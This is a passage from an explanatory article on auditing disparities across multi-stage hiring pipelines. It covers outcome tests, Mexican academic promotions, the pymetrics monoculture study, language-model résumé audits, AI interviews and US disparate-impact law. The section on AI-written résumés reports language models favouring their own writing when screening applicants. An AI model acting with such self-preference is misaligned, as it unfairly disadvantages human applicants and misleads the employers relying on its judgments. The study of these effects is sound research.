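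If a higher bar lets through stronger candidates, an auditor might hope to detect it by checking how well those candidates do later. Economists call this an *outcome test*. For example, if a bank demands more of applicants from one group, the borrowers it accepts from that group should repay more often than its other borrowers. Similarly, people hired from a disadvantaged group should perform better on the job than other hires.

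The logic is sound for people who only just passed. In the two-gate example, the weakest A member to pass the first gate has an unbiased score of 0, and the weakest B member has 0.3. But auditors usually compare averages, which also include everyone far above the bar. The groups' averages can differ for reasons unrelated to the bar, a problem economists call *infra-marginality*. The next table compares four versions of group B with the same group A at a single gate. Half of group A passes, and those who pass average 0.80.

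| Group B | B's pass rate | Average of B's survivors | Conclusion from the averages | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as A, marked down by 0.3 | 38% | 1.00 | Higher bar for B | Yes |
| Average 0.3 higher than A's, no bias | 62% | 0.92 | Higher bar for B | No |
| Average 0.5 lower than A's, no bias | 31% | 0.64 | Lower bar for B | No |
| Same average as A, standard deviation 0.7, marked down by 0.3 | 33% | 0.76 | Slightly lower bar for B | No |

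In the second and third rows, the test indicates a difference in treatment where there is none. In the fourth row, the bias is as large as in the first, but B has so few very high scorers that its survivors do slightly worse than A's.

Also checking pass rates rules out some of these errors. If two groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the group with the lower average will have both a lower pass rate and weaker survivors under a common bar, so only a higher bar can give it a lower pass rate and stronger survivors. The argument fails if the spreads differ. If B's scores had an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.3, an unbiased gate would pass 35% of B, and those survivors would average 0.88, the same pattern that a higher bar would produce.

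The measure of later performance can be biased too. If managers mark B's employees down by 0.3, B's survivors in the first row will have an average rating of 0.70 instead of 1.00. They will then look weaker than A's survivors, and the test will point in the wrong direction.

### Publications and promotion in Mexico

*Unpacking gender discrepancies in academic promotion across STEM fields in Mexico* (Lanahan, Gonzalez-Brambila and Armanios, 2025) describes a large real case in which women had lower promotion rates but stronger publication records than men. It covers 18,799 researchers, 28% of them women, who belonged to Mexico's National System of Researchers between 1991 and 2011. The programme pays members a monthly stipend and ranks them as Candidates or at Levels 1 to 3. In each field, a committee of 14 eminent researchers decides on admissions and promotions, giving the most weight to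 publications.

The study's abstract reports that 13% of women and 22% of men reached Level 2. The detailed results show that these are shares of all members, including people who never rose above Candidate, though they could easily be mistaken for promotion rates from Level 1. Dividing each level's share by the share for the level below gives approximate stage ratios.

| Level | Women who reached it | Men who reached it | Cumulative ratio | Women's rate from level below | Men's rate from level below | Stage ratio |
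|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 70% | 0.94 | 66% | 70% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 13% | 22% | 0.59 | 20% | 31% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3% | 8% | 0.38 | 23% | 36% | 0.63 |

The calculation uses rounded percentages and assumes everyone at a level passed the levels below, although the committees can admit a researcher directly to a higher one. In this pipeline, the later gates look less fair than the first. Selection among survivors reduces the visible effect of a constant bias, but it can't hide a disadvantage that grows at higher levels or comes from new criteria.

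Women's participation grew over the two decades, so the women in the data had, on average, had fewer years to reach the upper levels. This may explain some of their disadvantage without any difference in treatment. The shares also don't distinguish Level 1 researchers who never applied for promotion from those the committee turned down. But women reached Level 1 at about the same age as men, around 40, while those who reached Level 2 did so later than men, at 48.6 on average compared with 46.8. Because this delay begins only after Level 1, it is harder to attribute to a late start.

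Women had more publications than men in the year before each promotion. Among everyone who ever reached a given level, the difference was 0.69 publications at Level 1, 2.51 at Level 2 and 3.61 at Level 3. Lanahan and colleagues think it is fairer to compare only people who rose no further than the level in question, because this removes the star researchers who went on to higher levels. The difference is then 0.58 at Level 1 and 1.20 at Level 2. But this method also groups people by later promotions, and it removes 36% of the men who reached Level 2 and only 23% of the women. If the committees set different bars for men and women at Level 3, that affects the comparison at Level 2.

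Another result includes people who did not advance, not just survivors. Around the time of their promotion to Level 1, women who never rose higher had published more than men who later reached Level 2. If publications decided promotion and the bar was the same for everyone, the men who advanced should generally have had stronger records. The comparison is indirect because it uses publications from around the Level 1 promotion, years before committees decided on Level 2.

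The groups also differ in ways that could distort the result of an outcome test. A third of the women worked in biology and chemistry, compared with 19% of the men, while men were more concentrated in engineering and physics. Each field has its own committee and publishing habits, so the overall averages combine results from different selection standards. Women's higher output came mainly from medicine, biotechnology and agriculture, and engineering. In the other two areas (physics, mathematics and earth sciences; biology and chemistry), the gap was smaller or men published more.

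The committees also assess more than publications. Level 2 requires successful mentoring, and Level 3 requires international leadership and prestige. One of the eight researchers interviewed said that at Level 3 the numbers no longer matter. Men with fewer papers might have done better on these other criteria, or the committees might have judged them more generously where the criteria were vague. Publication counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. None of the interviewees had noticed different criteria for men and women.

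Lanahan and colleagues suspect that all-male committees paid more attention to male candidates. Women's lead in publications was greatest in fields and years with no women at Level 3, the group from which committees are chosen, and had almost disappeared where women made up 10% of that group. However, the researchers had no records of who sat on each committee, so they inferred its likely make-up from the share of women at Level 3. That share varies by field and rose over time, but other things that affect publishing also vary by field and changed over time. The lead was also smaller among people who joined after 2001, which fits both their explanation and a general change in the programme.

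Women's lower promotion rates and stronger publication records together make it more plausible that women faced a higher bar than either would alone, because a difference in average output could not produce both. Differences in the spread of output, in field or in unmeasured criteria still could. To separate these explanations, an auditor would need each committee's decisions on all its applicants, including those it rejected, and a record of everything it considered.

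## What is known about disparity in AI hiring pipelines

Screening software scores every applicant who reaches it, so its records include the rejected candidates who are usually missing from studies of promotion. Vendors seldom share those records. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest set that outside researchers have studied. The data come from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games, and cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

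### One vendor's screen at 156 employers

Applicants play 12 or 16 games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role play from how random people in its database play. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5, who make up 58.2% of a position's applicants on average. Employers then choose whom to interview and hire. Bommasani and colleagues count applicants who aren't recommended as rejected, because a position attracts 2,404 applications on average and recruiters can't read them all.

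The company had already published an analysis that pooled every application to every employer and found no disparity large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data, but they did find disparity large enough to fail the rule when they tested each position separately.

| Group | Pass rate, all positions pooled | Ratio to White rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact | Adverse impact after correction |
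|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | – | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

Adverse impact here means an impact ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. The last column uses a stricter test because testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance. Gender gaps were much rarer, with only 17 positions (1.75% of those tested) showing adverse impact on women.

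Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, illustrates the effect of pooling with the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose it recommends 70% of Black and 60% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, and 30% and 50% for finance jobs. If each group's applications are split evenly between the two kinds of job, the pooled rates are 50% and 55%, a ratio of 0.91, but the ratio for finance jobs alone is 0.60. The higher warehouse rate doesn't help a Black applicant for a finance job, and US guidelines also assess adverse impact job by job.

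In the paper, 25.87% of Black applicants' applications (39,986) went to positions with adverse impact on their group. The summary reports this as 26% of Black applicants, and the headline of Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) also refers to applicants. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one such position is higher, at 30.70%. If Black applicants had been recommended for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

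The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions (out of 1,746) that had enough data on Black applicants. Race was missing for 59.8% of applicants and gender for 52.0%, partly because employers decide whether pymetrics may ask about them. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data led them to undercount the positions and people affected. That is likely, but the ratios could be wrong in either direction if applicants who state their race perform differently in the games from those who don't.

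These disparities arose even though pymetrics tries to remove them from each model before use and the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race. A model that satisfies the four-fifths rule on the data used to build it may fail the rule on actual applicants. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the lead researchers, said she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

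All these figures are stage ratios for a single gate, and they cover only people who finished the games. The study shows that a widely used AI gate can have a substantial disparity, but without data on whom employers interviewed or hired, it can't show how disparities combine from one gate to the next.

### Rejection by every employer

The study also found that 10% of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions got no recommendation. If each position independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only about 3% would be rejected by all four. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were rejected by all ten, which is also more than independent decisions would produce.

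Bommasani and colleagues call this *systemic rejection* and attribute it to *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many employers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Applicants who apply again within 330 days keep their earlier game results, and 12 of the games are the same for every position. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so an applicant to both would get the same score.

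Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections in that experiment followed the pattern expected from independent decisions, but Kline's team had designed the résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and employers who judge them separately would still tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can conclude about repeated rejection. Rejected applicants may also keep applying while those who find a job stop, which would leave more unsuccessful people among those with many applications.

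A simulation avoids that last problem. The researchers ran 495 models on 939 randomly chosen applicants, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When the simulation limited each applicant to a more realistic set of positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing at all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

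Repeated rejection at parallel employers differs from loss at successive gates because a job seeker needs only one offer but must pass every gate to get it. Agreement between the decisions therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. Suppose each decision passes 60% of group A and 48% of group B, a ratio of 0.80.

| Arrangement | Ratio if the two decisions are independent | Ratio if they are identical |
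|---|---|---|
| Two employers, passing either is enough | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Two gates at one employer, passing both is necessary | 0.64 | 0.80 |

When employers share a scoring model, the same people can be kept out of many companies, because applicants rejected by one employer get no new chance at the next. Reusing the score at a second gate within a company can also reduce the compounding of disparities there, because the second gate rejects nobody new.

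### The reply to critics of monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) disputes that shared algorithms exclude more people from work. With a fixed number of jobs and candidates, a shared algorithm changes who is unemployed but not how many people are. Suppose two companies each hire one of three candidates, and both rank them A, B, C. The first company hires A and rejects B, but the second hires B because A is no longer available. If the companies ranked the candidates differently, one of the three would still be left without a job.

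The argument that monoculture excludes more people often assumes that an employer hires everyone above a fixed score. Under that assumption, using a greater variety of algorithms gets more people hired, but only because it creates more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that passing a screen helps a candidate much if it doesn't lead to a job, though they accept that an interview can give people practice or confidence.

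They consider whether monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole racial or gender group. If each available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, relying on one algorithm would exclude that group, whereas using several might not. If no algorithm was that biased, a single one could not exclude a whole group, but several together still could, because a candidate whom every company ranks second may get no offer. They conclude that neither arrangement is clearly safer. A shared algorithm might also make discrimination easier to find and fix, since there is only one ranking to examine.

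They find an objection about accuracy more persuasive. Several independent algorithms that make different errors can together identify good candidates better than a single algorithm of equal quality. They note that an employer could get the same benefit by combining many algorithms into one, but are unsure whether this is practical.

This reply weakens any inference from systemic rejection to unemployment. The pymetrics screen has a fixed cutoff, and the data cover recommendations, not jobs. If employers fill the same number of posts either way, a job that a repeatedly rejected applicant doesn't get goes to someone else. The reply doesn't affect the first finding, because whether a position recommends Black applicants at less than 80% of the highest group's rate doesn't depend on whether other employers use the same vendor.

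### Few studies cover more than one gate

Very few studies follow real candidates through several AI gates. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that screening gets the most research attention, although vendors sell AI tools for every stage from writing the job advertisement to predicting which hires will stay. Zhao and colleagues simulated hiring committees with two stages, but used no real applicants.

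The Barcelona audit by Galdón-Clavell comes closest to measuring disparity across a whole hiring pipeline, and its gaps show why this is difficult. An analyst at the employment agency turns each vacancy into filters and keywords, searches a commercial platform, and makes a shortlist from the profiles it returns. Nobody records the keywords or the make-up of the group that the search leaves out, so the software's own pass rate can't be calculated. The agency also doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions on its shortlists, so the near-equal hiring figures for men and women are less reliable than the shortlisting figures.

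Even so, comparing the platform's matches with the shortlists showed gender differences that did not appear in the totals. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted, which implies that women were shortlisted at about 0.46 times the rate of men. Across all sectors, the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's was 1.01 for the lowest-paid jobs, 0.79 for mid-paid jobs and 0.83 for the highest-paid. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although shortlisting rates for both sexes fell by about half in that time.

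The audit couldn't separate the effects of the platform, the analyst and differences between candidates. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appeared in the data. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them from the records. Even complete pass rates would exclude people who were lost before the first gate.

### Language models as résumé screeners

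The evidence on language models comes mostly from *paired-résumé audits*, in which researchers give a model two applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. These audits test whether the model treats the two applications differently, whereas the pymetrics study measures outcomes. A model that ignores names can still have a low impact ratio if it rewards experience that one group is less likely to have.

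*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies. Each model had to answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. The table shows the percentage-point gap in the share of yes answers for five of the models.

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, favouring White names | 1.92, favouring men |
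| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80, favouring women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, favouring Black names | 2.12, favouring women |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37, favouring Black names | Not significant |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured White or male names. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for a small Llama model. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first reversed it and then brought it close to zero. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and the trend starts from a single model.

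How much a three-percentage-point gap matters depends on the pass rate. If a model passes 50% of one group and 47% of the other, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.94. If it passes 10% and 7%, the ratio is 0.70. The same small preference could therefore matter much more at an employer that interviews only a small share of its applicants.

Other audits have conflicting results on who benefits. In an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious résumés, described by its researchers in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, leading models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. The title of *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a different disadvantaged group. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, cites a test with 30,384 evaluations that found almost no effect of race or gender under its main conditions, but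 small effects with some models and contexts.

Some of the disagreement may come from the tests themselves. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the choice of audit method can matter about as much as the demographic bias being measured. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found that the order of two CVs also influences how models compare them.

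Disparity also depends on the type of job. In Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), six language models wrote 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, and language models then screened them. The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. As with the pymetrics data, an average over many jobs can conceal gaps in opposite directions. Even after direct references to gender were removed, a classifier could identify the assigned gender from the wording 81% of the time.

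Gaps in opposite directions can also offset each other. If a résumé screen passes women at 1.12 times the men's rate and recruiters then shortlist the remaining women at 0.90 times the men's rate, the cumulative ratio is about 1.0. If the employer replaced the screen with a model that passes women and men at equal rates, the cumulative ratio would fall to 0.90. None of these audits measured the decisions of the recruiters or interviewers who would act on the model's answers, so they can't show how often gaps offset each other in this way.

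### Résumés written by AI

Many applicants now use language models to write the résumés that other language models screen. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models favour their own writing. They had seven models rewrite 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common, then asked models to choose between versions. After controlling for quality, they found that most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one. On their measure, this preference ranged from 67% to 82% for the major models. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent.

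In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used for screening were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Telling the screening model to ignore who wrote the résumé, or combining its decisions with those of smaller models, reduced its preference for its own writing by 17% to 63%.

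In July 2026, Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reported that two commercial recruitment platforms scored generic AI-written CVs higher than human-written ones, even when the AI-written CVs left out obvious information. The platforms also gave identical CVs different scores on different attempts.

This preference creates a disparity between demographic groups if they use the tools at different rates, even though it isn't a bias against any group. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B use the employer's model, and that using it raises the chance of being shortlisted by 60%. With equal qualifications, B's shortlisting rate is then 0.91 of A's. At the lower estimate of 23%, it is 0.96. Either ratio would satisfy the four-fifths rule at this gate but still lower the cumulative ratio. A paired-résumé audit that changes only the names would miss the effect, because both versions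 have the same author.

### Adding an AI interview

AI interviews add a gate that many employers could not previously afford to apply to everyone. In the largest experiment, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews increased job offers by 12%, the number of people who started work by 18%, and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%.

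The micro1 experiments by Aka and colleagues tested what the AI interview adds to a résumé. In the first, all candidates had completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the report. Candidates those recruiters shortlisted passed the final human interview 46% of the time, compared with 29% for the other recruiters' choices. The hiring managers did not know which group a candidate came from. The second experiment made the AI interview part of a normal application process. The difference there was 20 percentage points, with a standard error of 11.8, and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

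The improvement may come partly from the interview checking claims on the résumé. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill on which the AI rated them "Not Familiar", the lowest rating. An applicant whose polished résumé gets past an AI screen may therefore lose that advantage at the next gate.

These higher pass rates are for finalists and exclude the roughly 75% of invited applicants who never completed the AI interview. Aka and colleagues found that gender, education, experience and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. They interpret this as a sign that motivation and other unmeasured factors matter more.

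That figure does not rule out a serious disparity. If two equally large groups completed an interview at rates of 29.3% and 20.7%, the overall completion rate would be 25%, and group membership would explain 1% of the variance in completion. The ratio of the two rates would be 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. To find out whether dropout harmed women, an auditor would need the completion rates for men and women.

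Another experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), did find a gender difference. It randomly assigned about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs to a recorded interview with no live interviewer, a live online interview, or no interview. The recorded interview, which AI would assess, cut the share of people who continued their application by about 53%. Many well-qualified applicants dropped out, and the fall was largest among women.

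Earlier experiments by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found the opposite effect, with women more likely to complete an application when they expected AI rather than people to assess it, partly because they expected less bias. The results are compatible because the earlier experiments compared AI with human assessment, while the later one compared recorded interviews with live interviews or no interview.

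In the earlier experiments, human evaluators also rated women lower than men, but the gap disappeared when the evaluators saw the applicants' AI scores. An AI interview could therefore reduce the number of women who reach the assessment while improving the ratings of those who do. An employer that began its audit with completed interviews would measure only the improvement.

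## Where the comparison with human careers fails

Applying leaky-pipeline research to AI hiring relies on an argument that people seldom spell out. It has four premises:

1. People drop out at a series of gates, and those who reach the end have passed every one.
2. Each gate adds its own penalty for the disadvantaged group.
3. The losses come from decisions at the gates, not from candidates' own choices.
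4. The remedy is therefore to fix the gates.

Career researchers have challenged all four as descriptions of careers. Some of the four fit a hiring round better than they fit the careers they were drawn from.

### Side routes and second chances

Cannady, Greenwald and Harris found in *Problematizing the STEM Pipeline Metaphor* (2014) that the path implied by the pipeline does not describe nearly half of the people who become scientists or engineers. Miller and Wai cite their finding that 39% of people with bachelor's degrees in science and engineering had not intended to enter these fields when researchers asked them at school. Yu Xie and Kimberlee Shauman had already criticised the metaphor in a 2003 book based on 17 datasets. According to *Women in Science*, O'Rand's review of the book, they found that women were more likely than men to switch into science after starting college in another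 subject. A count that follows only those who began in science misses these women. O'Rand also objects that the metaphor shows women's cumulative loss without specifying what causes it.

Miller and Wai partly defend the metaphor. They argue that careers become much more rigid after the doctorate, since someone with a humanities PhD could hardly move into a tenure-track post in physics. *Dismantle the pipeline* (2018), a Small Pond Science blog post that otherwise criticizes the metaphor, also accepts that the steps to a professorship are essentially compulsory.

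But side routes are common even after the doctorate. *Mapping scientists' career trajectories in the survey of doctorate recipients* (Edwards, Acheson-Field and colleagues, 2023) followed about 9,000 people who earned US science doctorates between 2000 and 2008. Seven to nine years later, 29% held tenure-track posts, and about a third of those had come from outside the academic track. That proportion was the same for women and men. The categories are rough, because the study counts anyone without a job at graduation as outside the track and any first academic job as inside it. Everyone in the sample had a doctorate, so although these routes bypassed some gates, they did not bypass that one.

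A hiring round offers fewer ways around a stage than a career does. In the second experiment by Aka and colleagues, on the micro1 platform, recruiters received the files of all 19,133 invited applicants who had not completed the AI interview. They could have shortlisted any of them, but considered only people who had completed it.

A scientist who returns after a break may also have new qualifications and will probably meet new judges, whereas someone who reapplies for a job may face the same model with the same information. Pymetrics, for example, reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. The premise that people must pass every gate in order therefore describes a hiring round fairly well, and multiplying the stage ratios summarizes a hiring round better than it summarizes a scientific career.

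### Many judges or one model

Over a career, people face different judges who look for different things. Early in the careers of the psychologists whom Zhao and colleagues followed, first-author papers best predicted who would stay in research. Later, staying was more closely tied to last-author papers, where the last position often goes to the senior researcher. A group can be disadvantaged on one measure but not the other, so a penalty at one stage doesn't imply a penalty at the next.

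Human judges also disagree with one another. Avery and colleagues had four professional recruiters rate the same 100 recorded interviews, and their scores correlated at 0.66. The researchers regard this as high agreement, but a candidate's score still depends a good deal on the luck of who rates the interview. The recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day, and a candidate's first answer influenced how they rated the rest. The AI tool's scores did not change over the day. This consistency removes some of the luck but does not reduce any bias in the model.

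Gates that use the same score add little to the disparity after the first, but tools from one vendor don't necessarily use the same score. The micro1 platform produces both a résumé score and an AI interview score, and they often disagree. Aka and colleagues ranked candidates on each score and compared the rankings. The third of candidates who gained most from the AI interview averaged 2.7 years' experience, compared with 5.6 years for the third who gained least. An auditor has to compare the scores themselves to find out how much two gates overlap.

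Gates can also have opposite effects. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the recorded interview deterred more women than men, but the share of women was then over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI tool's scores than on those based on the recruiters' scores. The assumption that each gate adds a penalty is therefore unreliable for both AI hiring and careers. Cumulative measurement remains useful because it doesn't depend on that assumption. The warning about late gates also applies to AI hiring, since earlier selection changes the pool whether people or software did it.

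### Withdrawal and rejection

Many people leave careers without anyone rejecting them. *Leaving Academia* (Fisher, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed staff at 100 US colleges and universities, including 4,425 whose partners were academics or had intended to be. Of those partners, 22% had given up on an academic career. A third of these did so at least partly for personal reasons, to put their partner's career or their family first. The rest had professional reasons, such as better jobs elsewhere or disappointment with academia. Women and men were about equally likely to leave overall, but women in medicine were more likely than men to leave for personal reasons.

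Critics of the pipeline metaphor say it ignores such decisions. Small Pond Science complains that it takes away people's agency, and Miller and Wai quote a Twitter user who felt that talk of leaks amounted to being called "a drip". Miller and Wai, like Cannady and colleagues, prefer the term "pathways". Fisher and colleagues see benefits in that term but warn that it can absolve institutions of responsibility for pushing people out. Their data illustrate the difficulty. If a university hires one member of a couple and makes no effort to find work for the other, the second person's departure is a personal choice that the university helped bring about.

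Job applicants leave AI-run stages as well. *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round* (Burleigh, 2026, in *Fortune*) reports that these candidates left because the employer required an AI interview. The finding comes from a survey of 2,950 active job seekers by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software. *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (Recruiting Headlines) reports that 38% had walked away from a process that included an AI interview and another 12% said they would. These percentages cover people who have ever left for this reason or say they would, so they don't show how many applicants leave at a typical AI interview.

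Dropout rates from AI interviews differed widely between two experiments, but they are not directly comparable. At micro1, about 75% of invited applicants did not complete the AI interview. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 5% of applicants ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to an AI, and that figure excludes people who left for other reasons. The applicants also differed, since Jabarian and Henkel studied people in the Philippines who had passed an initial screen for entry-level customer service jobs, while micro1's applicants wanted technical jobs. When Jabarian and Henkel's applicants could choose, 78% preferred the AI to a human recruiter, although those who did had lower test scores on average.

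Avery and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the gate from that of applicants' own plans, because they randomly assigned what people had to do next.

| Next step | Share who continued |
|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% |
| Live online interview | 68% |
| Recorded interview with no live interviewer | 40% |

About 15% of applicants would have left anyway. Requiring a live interview raised that share by 17 percentage points, and requiring a recorded interview instead raised it by 28. The live figure is the least certain because only 94 people were in that group. Telling applicants that AI rather than people would assess their recording lowered completion by only three points, which could be chance. In a separate experiment, people saw recorded interviews as less fair and expected more competition, because they believed that employers invite more candidates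 to them. An employer's records would show all the applicants who left as having withdrawn, but most of them left because of how the employer had designed the gate.

The recorded interview also created a gender gap. Men and women were equally likely to confirm their interest, but men were 5.1 percentage points more likely to complete the recording. About 40% completed it overall, so women's completion rate was roughly 0.88 times men's. The gap was smaller at micro1, where women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to drop out than men with similar résumés, a ratio of about 0.94. Both ratios satisfy the four-fifths rule, but if a gate with a ratio of 0.90 followed the recorded interview, the cumulative ratio would be 0.79, below the rule's 0.80 threshold.

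Some withdrawals probably reflect applicants' own priorities. Aka and colleagues checked LinkedIn profiles five months later and found that 16% of those who had not completed the AI interview listed new jobs, compared with 21% of those who had completed it and failed. This suggests that most of the dropouts had not left for better offers. The dropouts may have been searching less actively, although active job seekers may also be more likely to update their profiles.

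Selection gates do not cause all the losses in either human careers or multi-stage AI decisions, but not every withdrawal is a free choice. Career researchers follow a whole cohort and record how each person left. Auditors can do the same, counting withdrawals in the cumulative ratio while reporting them separately from rejections.

### Weeks instead of decades

The treatment of women in science can change faster than people move through the stages of a scientific career. In Miller and Wai's data on engineering, mathematics, computing and physical science, 2.7% of women and 4.1% of men who earned bachelor's degrees between 1986 and 1990 went on to a doctorate in those fields, a ratio of 0.65. For those who graduated between 1991 and 1995, the ratio was 0.97. Multiplying the older ratio by a recent one for tenure would give a cumulative ratio that described no actual group of women.

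A hiring round avoids most of this problem. Avery and colleagues advertised their vacancies for about two months, and an employer that automated every stage could finish sooner. Candidates' skills and family circumstances change little in that time, and the same intake faces every gate, so the stage ratios can be combined unless a vendor updates its model partway through.

Demographic inertia and the slow build-up of tiny biases therefore can't explain a shortage of women among those hired in a single round, and an employer can't expect time alone to correct it. Inertia still affects the workforce the new hires join, because employees may stay for decades.

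The short timescale also makes it easier to study people who were turned away. Nobody can know how a woman who left physics in 1985 would have fared before a tenure committee ten years later, because the committee would have judged a decade of work that she never did. If a résumé screen rejects an applicant on Monday, she will have changed little by Friday, and the employer could still invite her to the next assessment for research purposes.

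### What fixing the gates can achieve

Equal treatment at the gates may change little if the groups already differ greatly in size when they arrive. When Miller and Wai wrote, women earned 25% of US bachelor's degrees in physical science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Closing the gender gap in retention in these subjects during college would have raised that only to 27%. They expected more from encouraging women to move into these subjects from other fields. Cannady and colleagues similarly conclude that policies based on the pipeline do little to diversify or enlarge the scientific workforce.

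Finding Ada's *Has the leaky pipeline really been fixed?* argues that the metaphor is still largely accurate but questions its usefulness, because it implies that someone should stop the leak. British universities accepted 98,000 students onto science and engineering courses in 2013, and academia could never employ them all. Hiring also has far fewer places than applicants. In micro1's second experiment, recruiters shortlisted 70 of 34,493 applicants. Changing the gates could have added only a few more people to the shortlist, so a reasonable aim is to equalise the groups' chances rather than reduce the losses.

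Small Pond Science argues that the filters in science favour the kind of people who designed them, and that universities should remove part of the pipeline instead of patching it. That is difficult in science because schools, universities and funders each control different gates. An employer controls most of its own gates and could drop a recorded interview before its next hiring round. It may have little incentive to do so, because the interview mostly takes up applicants' time. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours on the AI interview for every hour it saved recruiters.

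Fixing the gates is thus a more practical remedy in hiring than in science, but in both fields it can't help people who never applied or who lacked the chance to gain the required qualifications.

### When software decides promotions

The comparison with careers is much closer when an employer uses AI to decide promotions. Employees would face the same system year after year, with time to gain skills, change departments, resign or come back. People already in senior posts would stay for years, so demographic inertia would apply again. Small differences in yearly scores could also accumulate, perhaps more steadily than under a succession of human managers.

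An annual audit would probably detect little of this. When Avery and colleagues looked up their applicants a year later, fewer than 2% appeared to have been promoted, too few to use promotion as a measure of success. An auditor of a promotion system would need to follow each cohort for several years, as career researchers do, and record which model version scored people each year.

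## What the law tells auditors to measure

US courts and agencies have dealt with multi-stage selection since the 1970s. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII without intending to, by using a requirement that disproportionately excludes one group and is unrelated to the job. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and they call intentional discrimination *disparate treatment*. Pass rates are central evidence in disparate-impact cases, so the result can depend on whether a court looks at one gate or the whole pipeline.

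### The bottom line

Under the "bottom line" rule in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, published by the EEOC, an employer first checks whether the total selection process for a job has an adverse impact, and evaluates the individual components if it does. Otherwise, the enforcement agencies normally won't ask about the components or take action over one of them. The exceptions include requirements, such as a minimum height, that courts have already found unrelated to the job.

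By contrast, an auditor of a single AI tool starts with one component and often stops there. The two methods can give different results for the same pipeline. In the earlier example, each of the four gates would pass its own audit, but the pipeline would fail the bottom-line check. Conversely, if a résumé screen has a ratio of 0.70 and later gates offset the disparity, an auditor of the screen would find a problem that the agencies would normally leave alone.

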